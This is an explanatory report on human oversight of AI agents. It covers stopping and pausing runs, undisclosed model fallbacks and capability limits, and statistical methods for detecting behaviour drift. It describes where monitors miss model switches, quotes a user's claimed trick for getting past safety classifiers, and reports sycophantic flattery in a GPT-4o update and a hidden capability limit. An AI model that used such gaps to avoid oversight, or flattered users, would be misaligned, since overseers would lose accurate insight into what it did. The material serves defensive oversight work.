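The first seven steps might take ten minutes, but the overseer cannot confirm the halt until the eighth. An hourly job shows no activity between runs, so the observation period must be longer than the longest interval between scheduled actions. The list of processes can also miss a running job, because it covers only the computers the overseer thought to check. Revoking the keys limits what a missed process can do.

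If the agent is causing serious damage, the overseer should revoke the keys first, even though this could leave an edit half-finished. Revoking keys is easier when each agent has its own, because revoking a shared key also locks out the people and other programs that use it.

### Pausing and resuming

A pause has to preserve what the agent needs to continue correctly, including the trace, the user's instructions, the permission settings, a list of changed files and open tasks, and any unanswered approval requests. The harness must also either pause the agent's sub-agents and scheduled jobs or record that they are still running.

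Joshi's rule is that the harness should log a tool call before running it if the call can change something, and log each result before showing it. After an interruption, every call then has either a real result or a note that its outcome is unknown and that the agent should check before repeating it. Without such a note, an agent that sent a payment just before the pause might send it again.

Joshi found that when a harness summarises a conversation, it may drop a decision the user made by clicking an option, because the harness stores the click as a tool result and not as the user's own words. The list of changed files could also come back empty after a restart.

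A paused run and an abandoned one can look identical from outside because neither is doing anything. A properly paused run has a saved state, a person responsible for it, and a date or condition for resuming. Nobody intends to continue an abandoned run, but it may still hold working keys, half-finished edits or a lock that prevents other programs from using a file. An expiry date on each pause lets the harness close forgotten runs. A harness may also resume deliberately stopped work when it restarts because, as Joshi warns, a marker left by a crash can survive the stop.

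The longer a pause lasts, the more of the agent's information goes out of date. In the shop example, suppliers may have changed their prices, a colleague may have edited the catalogue, and the agent's login may have expired. An approval the user gave for yesterday's prices may no longer be appropriate, and the user may want something different by now. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested web agents whose users added to, revised or withdrew a request partway through, and found that even capable agents often continued with stale assumptions. The study tested changes of instruction rather than long pauses, but a resumed agent has to make the same kind of adjustment.

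Before continuing, the agent should reread the files, compare them with the saved versions and check every call with an unknown outcome. The user should renew any approval that depended on old information. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* counts resuming without explicit clearance as a failure.

### How many agents have a documented way to stop?

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 prominent agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. The researchers used language models to find 95 candidates, then selected agents that could act with little supervision, were publicly available, and either attracted wide user interest or came from an important developer. Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, and at least one other annotator reviewed every entry. They relied on public information such as documentation, websites and demos, and did not test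 how the agents behaved. Developers had four weeks to send corrections, but substantive comments arrived for only four agents.

The researchers found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. They found none for four agents that can run autonomously: Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. The other six are in neither count. Some business platforms let the customer stop a faulty agent only by stopping all agents at once or withdrawing the whole deployment. Users of two of the five browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, could not easily intervene until the task had finished.

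The index uses "none found" where the researchers found no public information, and "none" only where they confirmed that a feature was absent, so any of the four agents might have a stop function that its developer has not documented. The researchers did not test the 20 documented functions, so some of them may not work. Joshi's harness also had a stop command, and it left a command running.

Perez's analysis of the AI Incident Database gives some indication of what is missing when harm occurs. Two language models classified the incidents, and Perez settled their disagreements about the autonomous systems. In 35 incidents with autonomous systems, a stop was feasible but absent. The missing element was technical in 30 of them and legal or institutional in the other five. However, most of the 30 involved vehicles or robots, and only six involved software agents.

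### Article 14 of the EU AI Act and ISO/IEC TS 8200

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems would normally include an agent that ranks job applicants, but not an ordinary coding agent. Overseers must be able to monitor the system and detect and address anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output. Under Article 14(4)(e), they must be able to interrupt the system with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state.

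These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had moved the start of the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Perez mainly criticises the Act for requiring a stop function without settling how people should use it. The developer must build the function and the organisation that deploys the system must arrange for human oversight, but the Act doesn't specify who may order a halt, what evidence they need or when the system may restart. What counts as a "safe state" also depends on the task. For the shop, it might mean restoring all the old prices, since a catalogue with a mix of old and new prices could be worse than either version.

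Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in only seven. Three of these, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, provide for stopping a system in operation. None of the 40 fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when to resume.

ISO/IEC TS 8200, a voluntary technical specification from 2024, covers the controllability of automated AI systems more generally. It addresses whether an outside observer can determine a system's state, how the system moves between states, and how control is transferred, including the cost of the transfer and how to handle uncertainty during it. In the shop, observable states would let the overseer tell "stopping" from "stopped". The transfer of control would be complete only once the overseer could edit the catalogue and the agents no longer could.

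## How does an overseer learn that an agent has switched model or mode?

After an agent switches model or mode, its heartbeats still arrive, its steps still finish and its stop reasons can look normal, so the overseer needs a separate signal of the switch. Whether that signal exists depends on who made the switch and whose software the overseer uses.

### Who makes the switch

The user makes some switches deliberately, but the harness and the model's provider can make others without asking.

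| Switch | Who triggers it | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| From planning to acting | Usually the user | The agent may now edit files |
| From asking to not asking for approval | Usually the user, sometimes the harness through its starting mode | Tool calls run without a click |
| Effort level | The user or developer, or else the model's default | How much reasoning the model applies |
| Shortening of the working context (compaction) | The harness | A summary replaces older messages |
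| Another model at a usage limit | The harness | A different model does the remaining work |
| Fallback after a safety check | The provider, where fallback is on | A usually less capable model answers |

A harness may show some changes more clearly than others. In the OpenAI forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a Codex user describes a planning mode, controls for reasoning effort and a wheel for the context window, but adds that Codex condenses the context in the background.

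Users also can't always tell who changed a setting. In another thread, *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex have been sunset in Codex with ChatGPT subscriptions*, a user found Codex's "personality" set to Friendly but believed, from memory, that it had started as Pragmatic, and couldn't explain the change. A dated log of setting changes would have shown whether and when it was changed.

Users of Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, have reported mode errors involving the choice of model. In the forum thread *Fable 5 selection switches to Composer and re-enables Composer model*, a user selected Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable public model, and sent a request. Cursor ran it on its default model, Composer 2.5 Fast, because the user had not accepted the data-retention terms for Fable 5. Cursor billed the work as Composer usage, and someone replying in the thread used the request's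 identifier to confirm the switch.

In June 2026 another user chose Claude Opus 4.8 and noticed that Cursor went back to Composer 2.5. The user reported a bug because the explanation was on a different screen, then discovered that the cause was a usage limit. According to *Selecting Opus 4.8 switches back to Composer 2.5* (2026), Cursor displayed "Switched to composer-2.5 after reaching API limit" in its Editor Mode but not in its Agent Mode.

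A switch of model can also make an agent lose its working context. *Cursor Auto-Switches to Composer 2.5 After API Limit Is Reached* (2026) is a report by a user who had built up a conversation of more than 480,000 tokens with Fable 5. When the user hit the limit, Cursor moved the session to Composer 2.5, which could not hold that much text, and the session lost its working context. Files from the last prompt were on the disk but no longer appeared in the session. The user wrote that Cursor "should just stop".

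### Four places where a switch can appear

An overseer can learn of a model change from an on-screen notice, a label on the response, a field in the data the provider returns, or the bill.

Anthropic's apps use the first two. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes a notice that explains the switch and a label that names the model behind the response. The notice appears where the switch happened, so a user who is away or has a dozen sessions open may never scroll back to it. The label is more useful to someone who reads the work the next morning, because it is on the response.

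Programs depend on the third place. A harness typically reaches its model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. In an example from Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a developer has requested Fable 5 and named Opus 4.8 as the fallback.

1. The harness sends a request to Fable 5.
2. A classifier, an automated check that sorts requests by subject, flags this one as a possible cyberattack. Fable 5 declines after reading 535 tokens and writing none.
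3. The API runs the same request on Opus 4.8, which reads 412 tokens and writes 264.
4. The harness receives a single reply. Its "model" field names Opus 4.8, and a "fallback" marker gives both models and the reason for the switch. A usage list records the two attempts separately.

The stop reason in this reply is "end_turn", the value for a normal ending, because Opus 4.8 finished its answer. A monitor that checks only stop reasons would miss the switch.

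The fallback marker is not fully reliable either. For about an hour after a switch, the API may send requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model. No model declines those requests, so the replies carry no marker. If an agent takes 40 more steps on Opus 4.8, a monitor that searches for the marker might report one switched step and miss the other 40. The model field and the usage list are correct for all 41. The API can also try the original model again at any time, so the harness has to check every reply.

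Streaming, in which the API delivers a response piece by piece, can also mislead an overseer about which model answered. If Fable 5 declines halfway through its answer, the first piece has already named Fable 5, and the new model's name arrives later. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) tells developers to rely on the usage list in the final record. It also warns that statistics based on the requested model will be wrong whenever a fallback model answers.

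Fallback can change the model for only part of a job. Bricken and colleagues explain that in Claude Code, only the sub-agent whose request a classifier declined moves to Opus, while the rest of the session stays on Fable 5. The model name at the top of the screen can be correct for the main agent but wrong for a sub-agent, so each sub-agent needs its own record of which model answered.

A new model may also have less information than the one it replaces. Models such as Fable 5.1 return their reasoning in blocks that some other models cannot read. When one of those other models takes over, the API drops the blocks, so the new model receives the user's messages but not the first model's reasoning.

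As a last resort, an overseer can check the bill. Anthropic charges each attempt at the rate of the model that ran it, so an unexpected charge for Opus can reveal a fallback. But the bill arrives after the work is done, and a total for each model doesn't show which model produced which answer. A user who also chose Opus deliberately that day could learn little from it. The declined attempt may not appear as a charge, since Anthropic doesn't bill for a cyber refusal that comes before any output. It does bill for refusals before output in biology and in the development of advanced language models.

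### When a third-party client loses the notice

Anthropic controls the notice in its own apps, but in a third-party client such as Cursor, another company decides what to do with the information in the API reply. After Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, users asked about this in Cursor's launch thread, *Claude Fable 5*. One wrote, "I don't want to be routed to Opus without knowing." That user would rather have stopped the chat and chosen Opus.

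The clearest answer is in a separate thread, *Is there any indication within Cursor when Fable 5 falls back*, where a user suspected that some runs had moved to Opus 4.8 but could find no sign of it. A respondent confirmed that the editor had no indicator for the switch and would still show the request as Fable 5. The user could find the switch only in the usage or billing breakdown. The respondent had logged a request for an indicator and said that other users had asked for one too.

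The reply described fallback as happening inside Anthropic. Cursor's documentation for the next version, *Claude Fable 5.1*, instead describes Cursor as sending the request to Opus. According to Anthropic, API customers have to turn fallback on, and the API response then names the model that answered. Cursor's software therefore probably received this information, but the editor did not show it.

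Cursor now appears to notify users when the model switches, or at least did in July. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 on 12 June because of US export controls and restored it on 1 July, according to a Claude system prompt that Willison (2026) quotes. After the model returned, a user in the *Claude Fable 5* thread asked whether Cursor would show a banner, a log entry or nothing. A reply quoted a message beginning "Fable 5 hit a safety filter". According to the message, the conversation has moved to Opus 4.8 and the user must start a new one to continue with Fable 5.

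However, the thread in which someone said there was no indicator has no clear date, so it may be older or newer than this reply. In June, another user had already seen a safety message offering Opus (*Provider Error*), which suggests that Cursor did not treat every blocked request the same way. As of September, the documentation for Fable 5.1 explained the automatic fallback but did not mention a notice. A Cursor user who needs to know which model did the work should still check the usage breakdown.

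### GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 (*GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, 2026). It was the first model the company treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that automated monitors checked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker cyber skills. OpenAI expected this to affect very little traffic but acknowledged that the monitors could misclassify legitimate work as an attack.

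In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), posted on Hacker News on 12 February, a user with a paid Codex plan describes working with the agent since the morning. In the afternoon it suddenly became much slower and felt "very different". The user turned on Codex's detailed logs and found a response, recorded at 20:41 UTC, whose model field read "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11". Its status was "completed" and its error field was empty. The user asked whether others had seen the same switch.

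The record was accurate, but the user looked at it only after becoming suspicious. Someone who blamed the slowness on a busy server would have had no reason to turn on a debug log. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, another user found the model about three times slower than its predecessor, did not know whether load was the cause, and hoped the problem would end with launch day. The Hacker News user later claimed to recognise the switch quickly from the agent's behaviour, but nobody tested the claim.

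OpenAI documented the rerouting before all its products displayed a notice. *Cyber Safety* said that only the latest alpha test version of the Codex command-line tool displayed a message, and that the other clients would follow within days. It also said that the checks applied mostly to whole accounts. One flagged task could therefore move a user's later, unrelated work to GPT-5.2, which makes the cause harder to guess. Users could regain access by verifying their identity, and OpenAI planned to check individual requests instead in most cases.

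Customers using the model through the API were due to get a clearer signal. *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* quotes an OpenAI policy under which an account that exceeded certain thresholds could temporarily lose access, and its requests would return an error with the code "cyber_policy". The error stops the work, but customers can't mistake it for an answer from the model they chose.

### The invisible limit in Claude Fable 5

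Anthropic launched Fable 5 with two kinds of safeguard. If a request touched on offensive cybersecurity or certain areas of biology and chemistry, Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice. The second kind of safeguard covered requests for help developing the most advanced language models, including work on the systems that train them and the design of chips for them.

Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, reproduces the original passage from the 319-page system card, the document in which Anthropic reports a model's safety tests. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would limit how useful the answers were, and the safeguards would "not be visible to the user". The passage names three methods:

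- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives.
- Steering vectors shift the model's internal activity while it generates a response.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of additional or existing weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

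An overseer would have found no sign of the limit in any of the four places. Fable 5 had produced the answer, so a label, a model field and a bill naming Fable 5 would all have been correct. The log would have looked the same with or without the limit, unlike in the GPT-5.3-Codex case, where the user could find the switch in a log because another model had answered.

Some press coverage confused the two mechanisms. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that Fable 5 quietly sent these requests to a lesser model and that the documentation did not disclose the restriction. The system card had disclosed the restriction and specified that the model would not change, but users were not told when the restriction applied.

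### The argument over visible and invisible safeguards

Researchers objected within hours of the release. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, describes the core complaint as a breach of the basic expectation that a tool will either do what the user asks or make clear that it won't. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to leading models in an "under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the case that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for the research it was hindering elsewhere, which would also be true if the limit were visible.

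For anyone who measures models, the main problem is that a hidden limit distorts the results. If a laboratory tests how well Fable 5 can debug a training system while the limit is active, it measures a weakened model and publishes the result as Fable 5's ability. A visible fallback also changes results, but the tester can account for it. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that Fable 5 performs much like Opus 4.8 on cyber tests because Opus 4.8 answers the flagged requests. Inspect, an evaluation tool from the UK's AI Security Institute, records which model served each response, according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*. That record would reveal a fallback but not the original Fable 5 limit.

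Anthropic quickly reversed the policy. By 10 June it had told Fortune it would make the safeguard visible, and on 11 June it revised the system card. In a statement quoted in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company promised that flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice every time, and that API users would receive a reason for the refusal.

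In the same statement, Anthropic explained why it had originally made the safeguard invisible. A visible safeguard is easier to probe, because an attacker can keep rewording a request until the notice no longer appears. To withstand this, the classifier has to cover a wider range of wording, so it also blocks more harmless requests. An invisible safeguard gives the attacker no such feedback, so Anthropic could aim it more narrowly, with very few false positives (harmless requests wrongly flagged), and release the model sooner. The company called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised, but it stood by the underlying reasoning and warned that false positives would rise while it improved the visible version.

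In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that reasoning but still rejects the invisible design. He quotes a user who claimed, probably as a joke, to get past the classifiers by repeatedly adding "for safety reasons" and never writing "improve". But he argues that a hidden limit also harms users whose queries it never affects, because they can't rule out sabotage when they get an odd answer about machine learning. He would accept ten times as many interventions if users could see them. In his hypothetical case, users worry about 3% of queries although the limit affects only 0.03%, so at most one suspicion in a hundred could be right, and users couldn't tell which one.

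Mowshowitz also points out that every AI company trains its models to suppress some outputs, and that users do not see this either. But training changes a model for everyone, so a tester who measures the model also measures the suppression. The Fable 5 limit switched on for particular requests, so a test on other subjects would not have revealed it.

The rise in false positives may have been temporary. By September 2026 Anthropic listed the classifier for language-model development among those with the lowest false-positive rates, though its help pages gave no figures. If this is right, a visible safeguard can become fairly precise after a few months of adjustment. Outsiders still have to trust Anthropic's statement that no hidden limit remains, since only a statistical comparison of many answers could suggest otherwise.

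### Opus 5 and Opus 5.5

The current design shows users when the model changes and lets them decide whether it should change automatically. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains which model takes over. Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 pass flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. Opus 5.5 also passes certain requests about biology and language-model development to Opus 5. Anthropic blocks attempts to extract either model's internal reasoning instead of switching to another model.

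Suppose a user leaves Opus 5.5 to reorganise a laboratory's software overnight, and the agent opens a file on toxin design. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so this file could trigger a fallback even though the user never mentioned toxins. If it does, and automatic switching is on, as it is by default, Opus 5 takes over the request in the same conversation. The user sees a notice and a label on the response.

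The model picker, the menu for choosing a model, then stays on Opus 5 for the rest of the conversation, which gives the user a lasting sign of the switch. The weaker model can also end up doing the remaining six hours of work, including parts unrelated to toxins, because of one flagged file. The user can select Opus 5.5 again, but the flagged material is still in the conversation and may cause a second fallback, so Anthropic suggests editing the earlier message first.

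With automatic switching off, the conversation pauses at one in the morning and the agent sits idle until someone looks at it. The user can then edit the message and retry, or send it to a less capable model. Only models the user chose do any work, so this setting suits evaluations and jobs where a weaker model could do damage that is hard to spot. Automatic switching suits routine work where a weaker answer is better than none, as long as someone checks the labels afterwards.

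Anthropic says automatic switching works the same way across its apps, from the website to Claude Code. Developers who use the API have to set up fallback themselves. Until they do, a declined request returns the stop reason "refusal" with status code 200, which normally means success. If the refusal comes before any output, the reply is empty. A harness that ends its loop whenever a reply has no tool call, without checking the stop reason, would record that run as finished.

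## How can a change in behaviour be detected when nothing announces it?

An agent that fixed a bug on Monday may fail to fix the same bug on Tuesday, even if nothing about the agent has changed. The model generates text partly at random, and a small difference early in a run can lead to a different approach. One bad run is therefore weak evidence that the agent has changed.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this variation in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They ran agents on all 500 software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test set, ten times with each of twelve combinations of model, harness and settings. Within each combination, the best and worst success rates differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks words, to zero did not remove the variation, partly because the servers do not calculate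 exactly the same numbers each time.

Single tasks are even less predictable. In five attempts at each task, an agent based on the model DeepSWE-preview solved 15.5% of the tasks every time and another 37.4% only some of the time. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, found that runs varied most on long tasks across several applications, because such tasks have more points at which runs can diverge.

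### Separating the possible causes

A real fall in success does not have to come from the model. For an agent that repairs software, the cause could be any of these:

| What changed | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider serves a cheaper version | Send fixed prompts to the model without the harness |
| Instructions | An update tells the agent to write less | Restore the old instructions |
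| Tools | A search tool returns fewer results | Restore the old version of the tool |
| Stored memory | An outdated note misleads the agent | Start with empty memory |
| Surroundings | A software package the agent relies on has changed | Run in a saved copy of the old environment |
| Mix of tasks | Users bring harder bugs | Compare results on the same tasks |

Several causes can also act together. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI's Codex team investigated complaints that its coding agent had become worse after the launch of a new model in September 2025. The team tested one explanation after another for a week and found no single large fault. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so the team removed it. Results also got worse each time the harness condensed a conversation, which was happening in more sessions. A software bug made the agent switch languages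 mid-sentence, but it affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

Users were also connecting more external tools to Codex, which performed better with simpler set-ups in the team's tests. An overseer who looked only at the overall success rate could have mistaken this change in use for a change in the model.

### Repeating the same test tasks

Fixed test tasks remove the mix of tasks as an explanation. An overseer could set them up as follows.

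1. Choose 20 tasks that resemble the agent's real work, each with a check that the agent cannot edit.
2. Save a frozen copy of the instructions, tools, memory and files.
3. Run the tasks many times while the agent is working well, to find its normal success rate.
4. Repeat the tasks every day, both in the frozen copy and in the set-up that people actually use.
5. If the success rate falls, restore one part of the live set-up at a time and run the tasks again.

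Comparing the two versions helps locate the cause. If only the live version gets worse, the cause is probably in the instructions, tools, memory or surroundings. If both get worse, the model or the servers running it are more likely responsible.

The overseer should compare results task by task as well as on average. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes one configuration that led another by 0.054 on a family of tasks, with a single task contributing an advantage of 0.300. Repeating that task would show whether the lead was luck.

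Regular testing can become expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions DailyBench, a project that tested five models four times a day and ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Tests of agents usually cost more, since each task can take dozens of model requests.

### How many runs does it take?

The number of runs depends on the size of the fall and on how often the overseer is willing to be wrong. A common choice is 5% significance, which means a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of the chosen size. The standard formula for the number of runs needed before and after the suspected change is:

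n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the old and new success rates, and p̄ is their average. The value 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance and 0.84 to 80% power. For a fall from 90% to 80%, the formula gives (0.990 + 0.421)² ÷ 0.1², or about 199 runs before the change and 199 after.

| Fall in success rate | Runs before | Runs after |
|---|---|---|
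| 90% to 70% | 62 | 62 |
| 90% to 80% | 199 | 199 |
| 90% to 85% | 686 | 686 |
| 90% to 87% | 1,774 | 1,774 |
| 90% to 89% | 14,751 | 14,751 |

The number of runs needed grows quickly as the fall gets smaller, because the formula divides by the square of the fall. A team that runs 20 tests a day would need ten days to collect the 199 runs required after a ten-point fall, and about two years to collect enough after a one-point fall.

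The formula assumes that every run uses a newly chosen task. Repeating the same tasks produces less variation, because the agent nearly always solves some of them and almost never solves others. For example, DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% in a simple harness. With 500 newly chosen tasks each time, its scores would have had a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, but Bjarnason and colleagues observed only 1.0 when the tasks stayed the same. A fixed set can therefore need fewer runs, though the result applies only to the tasks in it.

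### Monitoring with a CUSUM chart

A before-and-after comparison needs a date to divide the runs, and drift seldom has a clear start date. Repeating the comparison every day would cause false alarms. At 5% significance, 365 separate daily tests would flag an agent that never changed about 18 times a year.

The CUSUM chart, short for "cumulative sum", was designed for continuous monitoring. It adds up small excesses of failures until they are too large to blame on chance:

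Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Sₜ is today's score, Sₜ₋₁ is yesterday's, and xₜ is today's number of failures. The allowance, k, is the number of failures per day that the overseer tolerates. The score never drops below zero, so a long good period cannot cancel out a later decline. The overseer investigates when the score reaches a threshold, h.

Suppose an agent does 20 test tasks a day and normally fails two of them. The overseer wants to know if failures rise to four a day, so k is set halfway between, at 3, and h at 6. In this series, the agent gets worse just before day 5:

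| Day | Failures | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 + 2 − 3 = −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 + 4 − 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 3 = −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 + 3 − 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 + 5 − 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 + 4 − 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 + 3 − 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 5 | 3 + 5 − 3 | 5 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 + 4 − 3 | 6, alarm |

The chart signals a change because the extra failures persist. No single day is alarming by itself, since even a healthy agent would have five or more failures about once every 23 days.

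The threshold determines how the overseer trades delay against false alarms. If the runs are independent, the averages for this example are:

| Threshold h | Days between false alarms | Days to detect a fall to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 125 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 760 | 6.2 |
| 8 | 4,450 | 8.2 |

Two more days of delay make false alarms about six times rarer. With h at 6, the chart detects the fall after about 125 runs, compared with 199 for the before-and-after comparison. However, it also needs a good estimate of the normal failure rate. The chart is much slower to detect smaller changes. If failures rise only from two to three a day, they match the allowance, and the alarm can take weeks.

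### Testing whether an API still serves the same model

Test tasks measure the whole agent, but another kind of test checks only the model, by comparing samples of its output from two dates or two providers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes an early version for checking companies that serve open models, whose weights anyone can download.

1. The auditor sends 25 prompts to the provider's API and to a trusted copy of the model, about ten times each.
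2. A program compares the answers position by position and counts how often they match.
3. If answers from the API match those from the trusted copy less often than answers from the same source match each other, the two models may differ.
4. To see how large a gap chance could produce, the program can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and measure the gap each time.

The test had a median power of 77.4% at 5% significance against changes such as quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to make it cheaper to run. Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a provider offers a model) that served Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. The test flagged 11 as different from the versions Meta had released, compared with the one or two expected by chance.

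Token probabilities make the test much cheaper. Before a model picks a token, it assigns a probability to every possible one, and some APIs return the most likely candidates with the logarithms of their probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues send the letter "x" and request one token. They repeat this to get an average log probability for each candidate, then compare the averages from two periods using the same shuffling method.

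The method was tested on 290 slightly altered versions of five small models. The accuracy score below is the chance that a test gives a higher reading for an altered model than for an unaltered one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | What it compares | Accuracy score | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra test | Answers to 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 | $332 |
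| Model Equality Testing | Answers of 50 tokens to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |
| Log-probability tracking | Probabilities for one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |

The researchers built both the best-performing method and the benchmark, which contains many changes too small for most users to notice. The method also needs an API that returns probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, only 23% of the reachable endpoints returned them.

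In real use, Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. At 5% significance, hourly tests could produce more than 400 false alarms per endpoint per year, so they flagged a change only when a reading exceeded a minimum size and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes at seven providers. None of the providers they contacted confirmed the details of a change, so the true false-alarm rate is unknown. One suspected change was probably a superficial change to how text is divided into tokens.

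*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for APIs that return only text. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely output. At the lowest temperature, even a tiny change in the model can break the tie, so an answer that used to alternate becomes constant. They report accuracy similar to that of methods that use probabilities, at a thirtieth of the cost of earlier text-only methods.

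### When a provider replaces the model for some requests

A provider that wants to save money might serve a quantized version of a model, or send some requests to a cheaper one. Mild quantization is hard to detect. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), none of three methods reliably identified 8-bit versions of the models Gemma and Mistral. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that quantized models scored almost the same as the originals on ordinary benchmarks.

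Partial replacement increases the number of queries an auditor needs. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives a formula for this:

m = ln(1/δ) ÷ (εq)

Here ε is the share of requests that go to the substitute, q is the chance that one of those requests reveals the substitution, and δ is the acceptable chance of missing it. If 10% of requests go to the substitute, 30% of those reveal it, and the acceptable chance of a miss is 5%, then m is about 100 queries. Requests to the correct model can look suspicious too, so the paper treats a sign as useful only if it appears at a rate above the false-positive rate of about 5%.

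*IMMACULATE* (2026) aims for far fewer false alarms by using verifiable computation, a way to prove how a computer produced a result. Its estimated false-positive rate is below 1 in 100,000 requests. At that level, it detects at least 1.3% of quantized requests and more than 40% of requests answered by a different model. Even a 1.3% detection rate can be enough, because if a provider quantizes every request, an auditor who checks 300 of them has a 98% chance of detecting at least one. But the experiments covered only thousands of requests, too few to measure the false-positive rate directly.

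Honest providers can also trigger an alarm by using a different temperature or different default instructions. *API-TAIL* (2026) distinguishes these changes from partial replacement of the claimed model by looking at individual answers. A different setting tends to shift all the answers slightly, while partial replacement leaves most of them normal and makes a few very unlikely for the claimed model.

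A negative result does not prove that the model is genuine. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used Model Equality Testing on unofficial resellers, warns that the test covers only the sampled prompts. A positive result gives the overseer a reason to run the test tasks again, but it does not show that the agent's work has become worse.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The update made the model more sycophantic. It tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts or encouraging impulsive decisions. By Sunday, after two days of monitoring user feedback and internal signals, OpenAI was sure something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

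OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that some expert testers had said before the release that the model felt "slightly off". But the automated tests looked good, and a trial group of users seemed to like the update. OpenAI trusted those results over the testers and released it.

None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, so more runs of the same tests would not have helped. User ratings also contributed to the problem, because OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. A drift towards flattery can therefore raise user satisfaction, at least for a while.

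### Anthropic's three faults of August 2025

In early August 2025, users began to report that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic could not at first distinguish these reports from the usual complaints, and it opened an investigation only in late August, when the reports had become more frequent. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three overlapping faults.

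| Fault | Began | Effect | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | Some requests to Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer conversations | Fixed on 4 September, with the rollout continuing until 18 September |
| Output corruption | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code | Reversed on 2 September |
| Compiler bug | 25 or 26 August | The model sometimes lost its most likely next token | Reversed on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

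The routing error initially affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across servers made the error much more common, and it peaked two days later at 16% of requests. About 30% of active Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted over the whole period. A user whose request reached the wrong server was likely to reach it again, so the error affected some people repeatedly while others saw nothing unusual. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a public status notice, announced on 12 September that the company had identified the causes.

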